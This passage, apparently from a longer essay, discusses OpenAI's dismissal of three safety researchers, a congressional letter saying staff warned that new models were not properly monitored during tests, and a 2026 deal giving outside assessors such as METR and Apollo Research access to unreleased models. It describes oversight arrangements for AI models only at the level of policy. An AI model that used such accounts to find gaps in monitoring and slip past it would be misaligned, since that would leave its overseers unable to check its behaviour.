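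The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

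Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't given anyone outside the company enough detail to check its claim. Disappearing messages also make it harder for the researchers to show what they did and didn't send. A company may dismiss people for leaking its secrets, even if they work on safety, and it may have good reasons not to publish its evidence.

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible even if the dismissals were fair, because an employee who doesn't know why the three were dismissed can't be sure how to avoid the same outcome. Clear rules on what staff may tell outside assessors, as Korbak proposes, would help either way.

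Protecting people who object would not have been enough in every case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports on a letter that 20 Democratic members of Congress sent to OpenAI that October. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. If this account is correct, the warning reached the executives, but they put the schedule first.

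OpenAI had proposed no outside monitor after the GPT-4o update, but in November 2026 it agreed to admit assessors from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to unreleased models, training data and some of the staff responsible. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

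Employees who want to raise something on their own initiative face another obstacle, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on a pre-approved list, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff and it expects to deepen these arrangements over time. For now, an employee who is afraid to be identified has less protection than a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA.
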